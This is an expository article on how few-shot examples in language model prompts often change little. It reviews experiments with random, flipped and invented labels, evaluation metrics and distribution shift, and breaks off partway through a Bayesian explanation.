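# Limits of in-context learning: when examples in a prompt change little and fail to transfer

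## Few-shot prompts and three ways their examples can fail to matter

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from instructions or examples in its prompt, without changes to its weights, the numbers set by training. The user writes a few solved cases followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the text with an answer. Because it needs no training run, the method is attractive for jobs such as hate speech detection, where a platform may want a classifier for a new rule at short notice. Yet the examples often help less than users expect. Sometimes they barely change accuracy or even lower it, and examples that help with one sort of input can be useless for another.

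Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named few-shot prompting in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, their report on GPT-3. This OpenAI model had 175 billion weights, and its prompts had room for roughly 10 to 100 examples. In their tests, larger models gained more from examples than smaller ones, and GPT-3 matched or beat systems trained for the task on a few benchmarks. They left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

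### From prompt to answer

A complete prompt for sorting film reviews might look like this:

> Decide whether each film review is positive or negative.
>
> Review: The plot drags and the jokes fall flat.
> Sentiment: Negative
>
> Review: A warm, funny film with a terrific lead.
> Sentiment: Positive
>
> Review: I walked out after an hour.
> Sentiment: Negative
>
> Review: I could happily have watched another hour.
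> Sentiment:

The top line is an instruction. Each of the three solved reviews is an example, an input with its answer (papers also use "exemplar", "demonstration" or "shot"). The last review, which has no answer, is the query. The label space is the set of allowed answers, here "Positive" and "Negative", and the label mapping is the rule that determines which review gets which label. A prompt with no examples is zero-shot, one with a handful is few-shot, and one with dozens to thousands is many-shot. In some tasks, each example also includes reasoning steps before its answer, a format called chain of thought.

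A language model gives a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. To classify the query, the experimenter looks up the probability of each allowed label after the final "Sentiment:" and takes the highest. Suppose "Positive" gets 0.42 and "Negative" 0.18, with the remaining 0.40 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. The answer is "Positive", and it would still be "Positive" at 0.042 against 0.018, since only the allowed labels compete. Write x₁, x₂, x₃ for the example reviews, y₁, y₂, y₃ for their labels, x for the query and Y for the label space. Then:

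answer = the y in Y with the largest P(y | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃, y₃, x)

Without examples, the quantity reduces to P(y | x). *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) used this rule, and *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) still defines the method the same way.

Long labels get lower probabilities than short ones simply because of their length, so Brown and colleagues usually compared the likelihood per token. On a few datasets they instead divided each label's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer:", which corrects for some phrases being more common than others. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes two further methods. One computes the perplexity of the whole text with each label filled in, where perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model. The other, the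 "channel" method, computes the probability of the query given the label.

Many applications skip the scoring and let the model write freely. As Xiao and Zhu (2026) point out in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, the reply may then be a full sentence, and a further step has to extract the label. Errors in that step can affect the results more than anything else. In *LAMUS*, Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026) had models sort sentences from US court opinions into six roles, such as "fact", "issue" and "analysis". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.41 percent, well below the roughly 17 percent expected from random guessing, which they attribute to failures in parsing its output. An example that only shows the expected form of an answer could help a great deal in such a setting, but hardly at all where the experimenter scores only the allowed labels.

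*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) divides a prompt into its format, its examples and their order, so even with a correct set of examples, the format and order remain to be chosen. With four fixed film-review examples and a small version of GPT-3, reordering alone could raise accuracy from 54.3 to 93.4 percent. Zhao and colleagues also replaced the query with "N/A", which has no sentiment. After one positive and one negative example, GPT-3 still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8 percent. Part of any label's score therefore comes from the rest of the prompt, whatever the query is.

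### Presence, content and number

"The examples hardly matter" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

The statement that examples don't matter can be a claim about their presence, their content or their number. The claim about presence is that a prompt with examples does no better than a prompt without them. Experimenters test this by comparing few-shot and zero-shot scores on the same queries. The claim about content is that it makes little difference which examples the prompt contains or whether their labels are right. To test this, experimenters keep the number of examples fixed and either corrupt the labels or swap in another set. The zero-shot score is not relevant here. The claim about number is that adding more examples after the first few helps little. Experimenters test this by comparing a small set with a larger one from the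 same source, both correctly labelled.

Suppose a model scores as follows on one batch of reviews. The figures are invented.

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Instruction, no examples | 64% |
| Instruction, 8 correct examples | 82% |
| Instruction, the same 8 reviews with random labels | 80% |
| Instruction, 64 correct examples | 83% |

The claim that the presence of examples doesn't matter is wrong here, because removing them lowers accuracy by 18 points. The claim that their content doesn't matter holds, at least for labels, because scrambling the labels lowers accuracy by only 2 points. The claim about number also holds, since 56 more examples add only 1 point. Someone who saw only the middle two rows and deleted the examples as useless would lose most of the prompt's benefit. The reverse pattern is just as possible, where correct examples don't change accuracy but wrong labels lower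 it.

Min and colleagues found that giving the examples random labels lowered most models' performance only slightly, and took this as a sign that the ability to do the task comes from training. Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell had drawn a similar conclusion in 2021 and had gone on to call examples unnecessary. Min and colleagues disagreed that examples are unnecessary. They considered examples the easiest and least ambiguous way to prompt a model for a task, and in most of their experiments prompts with examples clearly beat prompts without them.

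The apparent effect of including examples depends on what the "zero-shot" prompt contains. Brown and colleagues use a plain-language instruction, Min and colleagues use the input alone, and *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) uses the query followed by a tab character. When the baseline is a bare input, the measured effect of the examples includes telling the model what the task is, which a single sentence of instruction might have done as well. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) has a stricter baseline, because its zero-shot prompt already describes the task and constrains the form of the output, and its few-shot prompt adds examples to that same text.

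The meaning of "few" has also changed. That evaluation's "few-shot" prompts contain 100, 200 or 300 examples, too many to fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token window on most tasks. Flat performance between 8 and 32 examples therefore doesn't show what happens at 300. Min and colleagues saw little gain beyond 8, whereas Brown and colleagues described larger numbers as "usually but not always better" and, where they could, used separate data to choose the number for each task.

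Measuring a small difference also requires several random draws of examples. Two random sets of eight correctly labeled examples can easily produce scores that differ by more than the 2 points in the invented table, so one run with correct labels and one with random labels can't show whether the labels caused the gap. Min and colleagues drew five sets of 16 examples for most of their models and averaged the results.

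### Accuracy and macro-F1

Accuracy alone can hide a failure when most test items belong to one class. About 62 percent of the test sentences in Wang and colleagues' main experiments are facts, so a program that answers "fact" every time would score about 62 percent.

Macro-F1 avoids this problem. For each class, precision (P) is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the class's true members that the model labels correctly. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The program that always answers "fact" gets an F1 of about 0.77 on facts and zero on the other five classes, so its macro-F1 is about 0.13.

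The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Wang and colleagues used their legal data to train LegalBERT, a smaller model specialised in legal text, and Meta's general-purpose Llama 3 8B. LegalBERT scored slightly higher when they weighted each class by its size (0.81 against 0.80) but lower on macro-F1 (0.66 against 0.69), largely because it did badly on sentences that state legal rules.

*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) points out that researchers use two different formulas for macro-F1. It recommends the average of per-class scores given above, because the other formula can give a heavily biased classifier a misleadingly high score. Macro-F1 also doesn't show the direction of errors. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) shows that the score for a class depends only on how many cases the model gets right, how often it uses the label and how common the class is, so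 ten false alarms count the same as ten misses.

### Three kinds of mismatch

Examples may also fail because part of the prompt is out-of-distribution, meaning that it comes from a different source or follows a different rule than the data it is compared with. The term is meaningful only when that comparison is specified, and for in-context learning there are three possible comparisons. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) distinguished a gap between training data and prompt from a gap between examples and query. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) formally define all three for a small model that they trained only on prompts of numerical examples.

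| What differs | Name in Zhang and colleagues | Film-review case |
|---|---|---|
| Example inputs and query | Query shift | The examples are film reviews and the query is a complaint about a hotel |
| Prompt inputs and training inputs | Covariate shift | Examples and query are all reviews in a language almost absent from the training text |
| Label mapping in the prompt and mappings in training | Task shift | The reviews are ordinary, but "Positive" marks those with an even number of words |

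Each can occur without the others. Hotel complaints and film reviews are both plentiful on the web, so nothing in the top row is new to the model. This case is the most common in practice, where it is called out-of-domain. *Learn to Select* (2025), for instance, uses that term for examples from a different domain than the target task.

The court sentences are a likely case. Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B between 0 and 100 examples of generic legal language and tested it on sentences from Texas criminal courts. Accuracy was 67.23 percent with no examples, 65.53 with 40, 60.43 with 60 and 53.94 with 100, by which point the model was doing worse than the program that always answers "fact". They attribute the decline to the mismatch between generic and Texan legal language. They may be right, but they varied the number of examples and not their source, so a model that handles long prompts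 badly would produce a similar curve. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the test with Texan examples.

A gap between prompt and training data is harder to identify in a large model. Zhang and colleagues chose their training distribution and could write it out, but the training text of a commercial model is a vast mixture, as *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) notes. That paper instead treats high perplexity as a sign of unfamiliar text, and creates the unfamiliarity by putting wrong labels in the examples. This conflates two rows of the table, because a wrong label on an ordinary review changes the mapping but leaves the input as familiar as before. Brown and colleagues looked at how much examples improved GPT-3's scores. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, its score rose from 14.4 percent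 with no examples to 41.5 percent with many, while on the trivia set TriviaQA it rose from 64.3 to 71.2 percent. They suggested that the WebQuestions questions, or the style of their answers, were out-of-distribution for GPT-3. If so, the examples helped to repair the mismatch.

If the label mapping is familiar, the examples need only identify it, which is task recognition. If it is unfamiliar, the model has to learn it from the examples, which is task learning. A mapping can be new in detail but familiar in kind. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with straight-line rules. If a model trained on many slopes is given a new one from the same distribution, there is no shift. Sorting reviews by whether the writer would see the film again is probably new only in this weak sense, while sorting them by whether their word count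 is odd or even is much further from anything in ordinary text.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tests a mapping that conflicts with training. Qwen3-235B was given between 1 and 50 examples of three-digit sums with a multiplication sign in place of the plus sign. Its output was highly sensitive to the prompt at first, but became less so as consistent examples accumulated. When the wrong sign changed from one example to the next, large spikes in sensitivity persisted even with many examples. Nobody can check whether the training text ever used a multiplication sign for addition, so the paper presents the prompts as stand-ins for an unseen mapping and does not claim that the mapping was absent from training.

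## Random, flipped and invented labels

In 2022, Min and colleagues gave the examples in prompts random labels and found that most scores barely fell. This is the best-known evidence that the content of examples matters little, but later experiments qualified the result considerably. They examined individual datasets as well as averages, used larger models, and tried labels that were systematically wrong or meaningless.

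### The 2022 experiment

Min and colleagues used six models: GPT-2 Large and MetaICL with 774 million weights each, GPT-J with 6 billion, two fairseq models with 6.7 and 13 billion, and GPT-3 with 175 billion. MetaICL is GPT-2 Large trained further on many tasks formatted as prompts with examples. They ran every model with two scoring methods, direct and channel, and counted each combination as a model, which is why they report 12 models in their abstract.

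Direct scoring is the usual rule of taking the most probable label after the query. Channel scoring reverses the order. Each example puts its label before its input, the prompt ends with a candidate label, and the experimenter looks up how probable the query text is after that label. With k examples:

answer = the y in Y with the largest P(x | y₁, x₁, …, yₖ, xₖ, y)

Direct scoring picks the label y with the highest P(y | x), and channel scoring picks the one with the highest P(x | y). By Bayes' theorem, P(y | x) is proportional to P(x | y) × P(y), so the two methods would always agree if all labels were equally likely beforehand and the model's probabilities were perfectly consistent. Real models aren't that consistent, so the methods can give different answers. In direct scoring the model has to predict the label from the text, while in channel scoring it is given the label and has to predict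 the text.

Min and colleagues used 26 datasets, 16 for classification tasks such as sentiment, paraphrase and hate speech detection, and 10 for multiple-choice tasks. Prompts had 16 examples by default and almost no wording besides the inputs and labels. To save computing costs, they ran GPT-3 and the larger fairseq model on only six of the datasets. They scored classification by macro-F1 and multiple choice by accuracy.

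Replacing each correct label with a random draw from the label space lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, depending on the model. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and MetaICL lost less than 1 point. Part of this loss came from changing the proportions of the labels in the prompt rather than from breaking the label mapping, because a uniform random draw picks a rare label as often as a common one. When Min and colleagues drew the random labels at their true frequencies, the loss in classification under channel scoring shrank from 1.9 to 1.3 points for MetaICL and from 5.0 to 3.5 for GPT-J.

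If the labels contribute so little, something else in the examples must account for the benefit. Min and colleagues distinguished the label mapping, the kind of input text, the label space, and the format, meaning the pairing of inputs with labels. They built prompts that lacked one or more of these properties. The table adapts their illustration, which uses a dataset of financial news labeled "positive", "neutral" or "negative".

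| Version | Input | Label | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price. | neutral | Nothing |
| Random label | The same sentence | negative | Mapping |
| Unrelated text | Colour-printed lithograph. Very good condition. | neutral | Mapping, input text |
| Random English word | The same sentence | wave | Mapping, label space |
| Input only | The same sentence | none | Mapping, label space, format |
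| Label only | none | neutral | Mapping, input text, format |

Unrelated input text did far more damage than random labels. Min and colleagues replaced the task's inputs with sentences of similar length from a large collection of web news and gave them random labels from the task. Scores were 3 to 16 points lower than with the task's own inputs and random labels, both for GPT-J with either scoring method and for MetaICL with channel scoring. MetaICL with direct scoring was hardly affected. For GPT-J with direct scoring on multiple-choice tasks, examples with unrelated text were worse than no examples. This is a query shift, since the examples and the query come from different sources. They suggest that text of the same kind as the query makes the task more like the text continuation the model was trained on.

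Using random English words as labels lowered performance by 5 to 16 points under direct scoring. Under channel scoring, it lowered performance by only 0 to 2 points and sometimes improved it. This fits the difference between the two scoring methods, because a model benefits from seeing which labels are in use only if it has to produce them.

Removing the pairing of inputs with labels wiped out the benefit. Prompts that listed only inputs or only labels scored close to prompts without examples, or below them. With the pairing kept, MetaICL with direct scoring retained 95 percent of the improvement in classification, and 82 percent in multiple choice, even when the examples were unrelated sentences with random labels. With channel scoring, pairing the task's own inputs with random English words preserved 75 to 87 percent of the improvement. Using the query itself as the input of every example,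 each time with a random label, failed badly. Min and colleagues suspect that text repeated so often functions as a separator rather than an input.

Min and colleagues concluded that models "do not learn new tasks at test time" if learning means picking up the correspondence between inputs and labels, but that they do learn if it also includes adjusting to the inputs, labels and format of a task. The result fit a Bayesian explanation, in which examples are evidence about which familiar task the text belongs to. It also meant that anyone with unlabelled inputs could attach random labels to them and get nearly the full benefit of examples. But Min and colleagues warned that in-context learning may fail on a task whose mapping the model hadn't already learned in training.

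The study's data contained exceptions. Random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on the financial news dataset, and a few hate speech datasets also showed clear drops. More importantly, GPT-2, GPT-J and the smaller fairseq model with direct scoring were not significantly better than guessing on many classification datasets, even with correct labels. Bad labels can't reduce the accuracy of a model that is already guessing, so every such dataset pulls the average drop towards zero.

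### Random labels and always-wrong labels

Random labels differ from wrong labels because a uniform random draw from m possible labels is correct one time in m on average. In a two-label task with 16 examples, about 8 random labels are therefore correct, and the prompt contains no evidence for either the usual mapping or its reverse. If all 16 labels are wrong, the prompt is consistent evidence for the reverse mapping and is as informative as one with correct labels.

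Suppose a model can classify film reviews as positive or negative with 85 percent accuracy, and the two kinds are equally common. The table shows the model's expected accuracy against the true labels if it relies entirely on its training or entirely on the mapping in the prompt.

| Labels in the examples | Relies on training | Follows the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 85% | 85% |
| Random | 85% | 50% |
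| All wrong | 85% | 15% |

Real models fall between ignoring flipped labels and following them completely. When all the labels are wrong, a score near 50 percent means the model no longer consistently gives its usual answers but has not switched to the reversed ones. Some experiments score answers against the flipped labels instead of the correct ones, which turns 15 percent into 85, so the same behaviour can look like a collapse in one paper and a success in another.

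Consistently swapping labels, so that every "positive" becomes "neutral", establishes a new rule. Min and colleagues instead picked a wrong label at random for each example. With three or more labels, one positive sentence might then get "neutral" and the next "negative", which gives evidence against the correct label without establishing a consistent replacement.

When the original experiment used only wrong labels, MetaICL kept 92 percent of the benefit of examples in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97 percent of the benefit in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification, where it still did better than without examples. The mapping from inputs to labels in the prompt therefore affected at least one model.

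### What the averages hid

Min and colleagues mostly reported averages over many datasets. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, looked at the datasets one by one. They tested GPT-J and the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX on 17 classification datasets with 16 examples per prompt, mainly using direct scoring and accuracy. They made 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the labels correct and fitted a straight line to the results:

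accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of correct labels)

They call the slope β₁ the sensitivity. Its average across the datasets was as high as 0.309, meaning that accuracy fell by about 31 percentage points between a prompt with only correct labels and one with only wrong labels. The average again combines very different results, as these accuracy figures from their full results show.

| Dataset and model | No examples | All wrong | Random | All correct |
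|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-NeoX | 74.5 | 70.7 | 84.9 | 88.3 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | 75.5 | 49.4 | 53.6 | 90.3 |
| Financial news, GPT-NeoX | 21.9 | 25.0 | 33.6 | 80.2 |
| Types of question, GPT-NeoX | 21.2 | 34.8 | 42.6 | 67.4 |
| Pairs of medical questions, GPT-NeoX | 49.5 | 49.3 | 51.1 | 51.9 |
| Forum posts with hate speech, GPT-J | 89.5 | 14.0 | 64.0 | 80.5 |

In the medical task, the model has to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. GPT-NeoX scored about 50 percent whatever the labels were, because it was guessing. Yoo and colleagues found generally that where sensitivity to labels was below 0.1, the model was struggling with the task itself. In such cases, insensitivity to labels is not evidence that the model already knows the answers.

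A second measure, the ground-truth label effect ratio, gives the share of the benefit that disappears when the labels are random:

ratio = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy without examples)

On film reviews, the ratio is about a quarter for GPT-NeoX. For GPT-J, random labels brought accuracy below the level without examples, so the ratio exceeds 1, though Yoo and colleagues cap it at 1. On the same reviews, then, the labels were a minor factor for GPT-NeoX and decisive for GPT-J. The individual figures are noisy, however. In a two-label task, "random" and "half correct" are almost the same condition, yet GPT-NeoX averaged 84.9 percent on film reviews with random labels and 70.8 percent with half of them correct. Five draws of examples were too few to give a dependable figure for a single dataset, and the pattern across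 datasets is more reliable.

The most dramatic result, on the hate speech dataset, is also the most misleading, because a change in label proportions probably caused the collapse more than the broken mapping between inputs and labels did. In their introduction, Yoo and colleagues mention a difference of 80 points between correct and wrong labels, while their full results for GPT-J show about 67. One label is far more common than the others in this dataset, so making every label wrong removes most of its occurrences from the prompt. Yoo and colleagues also shuffled the 16 correct labels among the same inputs, which destroys the mapping but keeps the proportions. With shuffled labels, GPT-J scored 87.7 percent, more than with correct ones.

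GPT-J was not detecting hate speech even without examples. Its accuracy of 89.5 percent and macro-F1 of 47.2 are what a program would get by giving every post the most common label. The macro-F1 was 47.9 with correct examples and 47.1 with shuffled ones. Yoo and colleagues suspected that label proportions were inflating their results, so they repeated the test on the unbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label in the prompt. The average sensitivity was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, so the mapping from inputs to labels matters apart from the proportions.

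Yoo and colleagues also found why their results seemed to disagree so sharply with those of Min and colleagues. Channel scoring, a longer task description, and correcting for the model's bias towards certain labels with the method of Zhao and colleagues all make models less sensitive to wrong labels. More examples make them more sensitive. Yoo and colleagues reproduced the small effect using channel scoring, macro-F1 and five datasets, and got a large one using direct scoring, accuracy and all 17 datasets. They did not dispute that input text and format matter, and noted that Min and colleagues had found even stronger effects from these.

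Accuracy can also miss changes in a model's probabilities that don't change its top answer. If random labels lower the probability of the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.6 in a two-label task, the model still gives that answer. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore recorded log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. They tested the open LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, with every number of examples from zero up to the most that fitted in the prompt. This took only a single pass over a long prompt, because a model assigns probabilities at every position, and those for the tenth example's label are based on the nine examples before it.

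With random labels, the log likelihood of LLaMA-2 70B fell on all nine tasks. The drop was 0.80 on news topics, 0.51 on film reviews, 0.34 on hate speech and 0.04 on one paraphrase task. If the logarithms are natural, a drop of 0.51 means the probability of the correct label falls to about 60 percent of its former value on a typical review. The Falcon models also lost likelihood on film reviews, but only Falcon 40B lost much accuracy. Someone who uses only the model's top answer may not notice the loss, but a platform that removes posts above a certain probability of being hateful would.

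Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why Min and colleagues found so little damage from random labels. Min and colleagues used measures that ignored the models' probabilities. They mostly used 16 examples, and random labels do more damage in longer prompts. GPT-3 was their only model with more than 20 billion weights, and larger models react more strongly to random labels. On some tasks, the models may also have been close to guessing. The second and third reasons suggest that the original result depended on the prompt lengths and models of its time.

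### Invented labels

Tests with random labels measure how well a model does when the prompt contains no usable mapping from inputs to labels. To test whether the model can learn such a mapping, experimenters have to remove the hints that label names provide. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) used both tests in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* to measure task recognition and task learning separately.

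In pure task recognition, the pairing of inputs and labels is irrelevant. The model would give the same probabilities if the inputs and labels came as two separate lists:

P(y | x, pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ)) = P(y | x, inputs {x₁, …, xₖ}, labels {y₁, …, yₖ})

A model can identify sentiment classification just from seeing film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative". Pan and colleagues measured this ability by assigning the labels at random. To measure task learning, they replaced the labels with numbers and removed all wording that could reveal the task, so a review might be followed only by "1". Because numbers also have associations, such as "0" with "negative", they drew a new assignment of numbers to classes for every prompt.

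The experiments covered 16 datasets and used GPT-3 models of 350 million to 175 billion weights, along with two open families, LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) and OPT (350 million to 66 billion). With random labels, the smallest GPT-3 model was already about 10 points above guessing after only 8 examples, and neither larger models nor more examples raised accuracy much. With numbers as labels, small models gained little from additional examples, but large ones improved steeply. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with numbers as with correct ordinary labels. LLaMA 65B also improved but still did worse with numbers than with correct ordinary labels. The gains were smaller on inference tasks, where the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

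Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues found the same dependence on size when they used the labels "foo" and "bar". Their paper, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), covers seven tasks and includes Google's PaLM models, which differ only in size. On one inference task, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights scored close to chance, while the 540-billion version scored well above it. Two smaller versions of Codex, OpenAI's model for program code, also scored close to chance on this task and on a hate speech task. The largest Codex model exceeded 80 percent on both.

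The distinction explains much of the 2022 result. Most of Min and colleagues' models had 13 billion weights or fewer and read 16 examples, and under those conditions performance comes mostly from recognising the task. But accuracy with random labels also depends on how closely a model follows those labels. A larger model may recognise the task better and also follow the misleading labels more closely, and these effects could cancel out, leaving accuracy flat as models get larger.

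Number labels are also a weaker test than they seem. The model can already tell positive reviews from negative ones, so it only has to work out which number stands for which. It could even copy the label of the most similar example. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that connecting the examples to concepts from training could count as an advanced form of recognition. A stricter test needs categories that can't have been in the training text.

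Kossen and colleagues built such a test from private messages between two of the paper's authors, asking the model to identify who wrote each one. A model may know that people write differently, but it can't have known these two styles beforehand. All of the models except a small instruction-tuned Falcon did better than guessing, and LLaMA-2 improved with more examples and greater size. Wei and colleagues used a task further from natural language, in which each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 and the label depended on whether a hidden linear formula put the list above or below a threshold. With 16 examples per class, the largest Codex model did better than guessing by 19 points, and smaller versions by no more than 9.

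These results show that models can pick up a mapping from a prompt, but an advantage of 19 points over guessing is modest when all 32 examples follow the rule.

Later papers use the same two terms for other measurements. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) defines recognition as how far the model scores the best allowed label above irrelevant words, and learning as how far it scores the correct label above the wrong ones. Under this definition, a model that already knows how to sort film reviews can score well on "learning" without learning anything from the examples. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024), Wang, Tang and colleagues tracked both abilities through training and found that they compete, and that stronger competition goes with weaker in-context learning.

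### Flipped labels

Unlike an invented label, a flipped label requires the model to overcome prior knowledge, because "negative" after an enthusiastic review contradicts the ordinary meaning of the word. Wei and colleagues flipped a growing share of the labels in their two-label tasks, using 16 examples per class and 100 queries per dataset, and measured accuracy against the true labels.

The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 percent with correct labels to 22.5 percent with all labels flipped. If it had followed the flipped labels completely, it would have scored 9.7 percent, so it reversed most of its answers but not all. PaLM models went as low as 31 percent. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about 50 percent, even at 175 billion parameters. On nearly every task, models were more accurate with the invented labels "foo" and "bar" than with flipped labels.

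Wei and colleagues conclude that models gain the ability to override the meaning of labels as they get larger. The PaLM comparison supports this best, because the models share their training data and method. The OpenAI models are weaker evidence, because OpenAI did not publish the size of text-davinci-002, and Wei and colleagues have to count the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 as a "small" model to fit the pattern. Differences in training could explain the gap between these two models just as well as size.

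Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. It was better than PaLM at learning "foo" and "bar" as labels, by 9.6 points for the smallest version. But with all labels flipped, none of the Flan-PaLM models scored below random guessing. Instruction tuning had made the models better at learning new labels but also more likely to rely on the usual meanings of familiar ones.

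Kossen and colleagues dispute both halves of the conclusion about size. They found that even smaller models could do better than guessing when scored against the flipped labels, so small models do change their answers. Large models, meanwhile, never fully adopted the flipped mapping. Predictions remained less certain with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, and this gap stopped shrinking as examples were added and was still present when the prompt was full. Telling the models about the flip helped at first, but the benefit disappeared with more examples. The labels "A" and "B" were equally easy to learn whichever way they were assigned to the classes. Models learned them more slowly than the ordinary labels but faster than the flipped ones.

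The disagreement is smaller than it seems. When the prompt contains flipped labels, text-davinci-002 scores 22.5 percent against the true labels, so it follows the flipped ones on 77.5 percent of queries. When the labels are correct, it follows them on 90.3 percent. Wei and colleagues emphasise that most answers flipped, while Kossen and colleagues emphasise those that did not, and whether this counts as overriding the training depends partly on the definition. They disagree more about small models. Kossen and colleagues used other models, often more examples and a measure that detects small shifts, and any of these could explain the difference.

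The order of the examples also matters. Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of examples with ordinary and flipped labels, placing the ordinary ones first, placing the flipped ones first, or alternating the two. The models favoured whichever mapping came last, closest to the query. A block of wrongly labelled examples can therefore do more harm at the end of a prompt than at the beginning.

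### Newer models

Two groups repeated these tests in 2025 on small, recent open models. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) followed Min and colleagues' procedure with seven models of about 1 billion weights, including Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. On 16 of the original datasets, performance varied significantly with the share of correct labels, contrary to the 2022 finding. Adding examples made the results worse when at most a quarter of the labels were correct, and helped all but two of the models when three quarters were correct. Most of the performance curves still levelled off after about 8 examples, as in 2022.

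These models are no larger than many in the original experiment, so size can't explain the stronger effect. Newer training may be the reason, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

The other replication tested flipped labels on eight models of 1 to 12 billion weights. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, reports detailed results for Llama 3.1 8B with instruction tuning, on eight tasks and with up to 8 examples. Average accuracy was 69.5 percent without examples, 79.3 with correct ones and 52.8 with flipped ones, measured against the true labels. Three of the tasks looked like this:

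| Task | No examples | 8 correct | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| Hate speech | 66.4 | 66.8 | 53.7 |
| Duplicate questions | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 |

On film reviews, the model followed the flipped labels about half the time, so it had stopped consistently giving its usual answers but had not adopted the new rule. On duplicate questions, by contrast, accuracy rose by 31 points from 40.6 percent even though all 8 example labels were wrong. The starting accuracy was below chance for two labels, so the model may have been heavily favouring one answer until the examples showed that both were in use.

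Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot flip the meaning of labels, citing a "semantic override rate" of zero. That rate doesn't support the conclusion, because it counts only answers that match both the true and the flipped label, and no answer can match both. The accuracies do support it, but only for short prompts. On the sentiment tasks, one flipped example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, and accuracy could fall further with 30.

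Wang, Tse and Zhu reached the opposite conclusion, that all of their models can learn flipped labels. They used a fixed swap, gave up to 32 examples and measured the gain over prompts without examples. If they also scored that baseline against the flipped labels, a large gain could still leave a model near chance. Scored that way, Llama 3.1's accuracy on film reviews would change from 90.4 to 9.6 percent without examples, and from 47.4 to 52.6 percent with flipped examples. The flipped examples would then count as a gain of 43 points, although the model would still be doing little better than chance. The two papers may therefore be describing much the same behaviour.

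*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped "Yes" and "No" in a set of reasoning tasks. Models that only had examples in the prompt struggled severely, while fine-tuned models did significantly better, especially when they also had examples in the prompt.

Prompts often contain both examples and a written definition of the labels. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) compares their effects by changing the label mapping in each independently. It also tests the language model against a simple program that gives the query the majority label of its nearest examples, which would show whether the model adds anything beyond text similarity.

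Replications on models with 1 to 12 billion weights are weak evidence about the leading commercial systems of 2026. The trends from 2023 don't clearly predict how those systems behave either. Larger models followed flipped labels more readily, but instruction tuning made models of the same size follow them less, and today's commercial systems are both large and instruction-tuned.

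## How examples select a task inside the model

A model may treat the examples in a prompt as evidence about which familiar task the prompt belongs to, which can explain much of the difference between the effects of random and flipped labels. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) developed this idea mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits them with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning. Other researchers have looked for the selected task in a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while reading a prompt.

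### A weighted average over tasks

Much of the text that models train on follows patterns. A short biography, for instance, often goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the type of document from its opening lines. Xie and colleagues call the hidden pattern a concept. In their example, a prompt contains the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". The lines fit the biography concept, so the next word should be a nationality.

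Because the model can't be certain of the concept, its prediction is an average over all of them:

P(y | S, x) = Σ_θ P(y | S, x, θ) × P(θ | S, x)

Here S is the list of solved examples, x is the query, y is a possible answer and θ is a concept. The sum runs over all concepts from training (Xie and colleagues write an integral, which also allows a continuous range of them). P(y | S, x, θ) is the probability of the answer if θ is the right concept. P(θ | S, x) is the weight of that concept given the prompt, and Bayes' theorem determines it:

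P(θ | S, x) ∝ P(θ) × P(S, x | θ)

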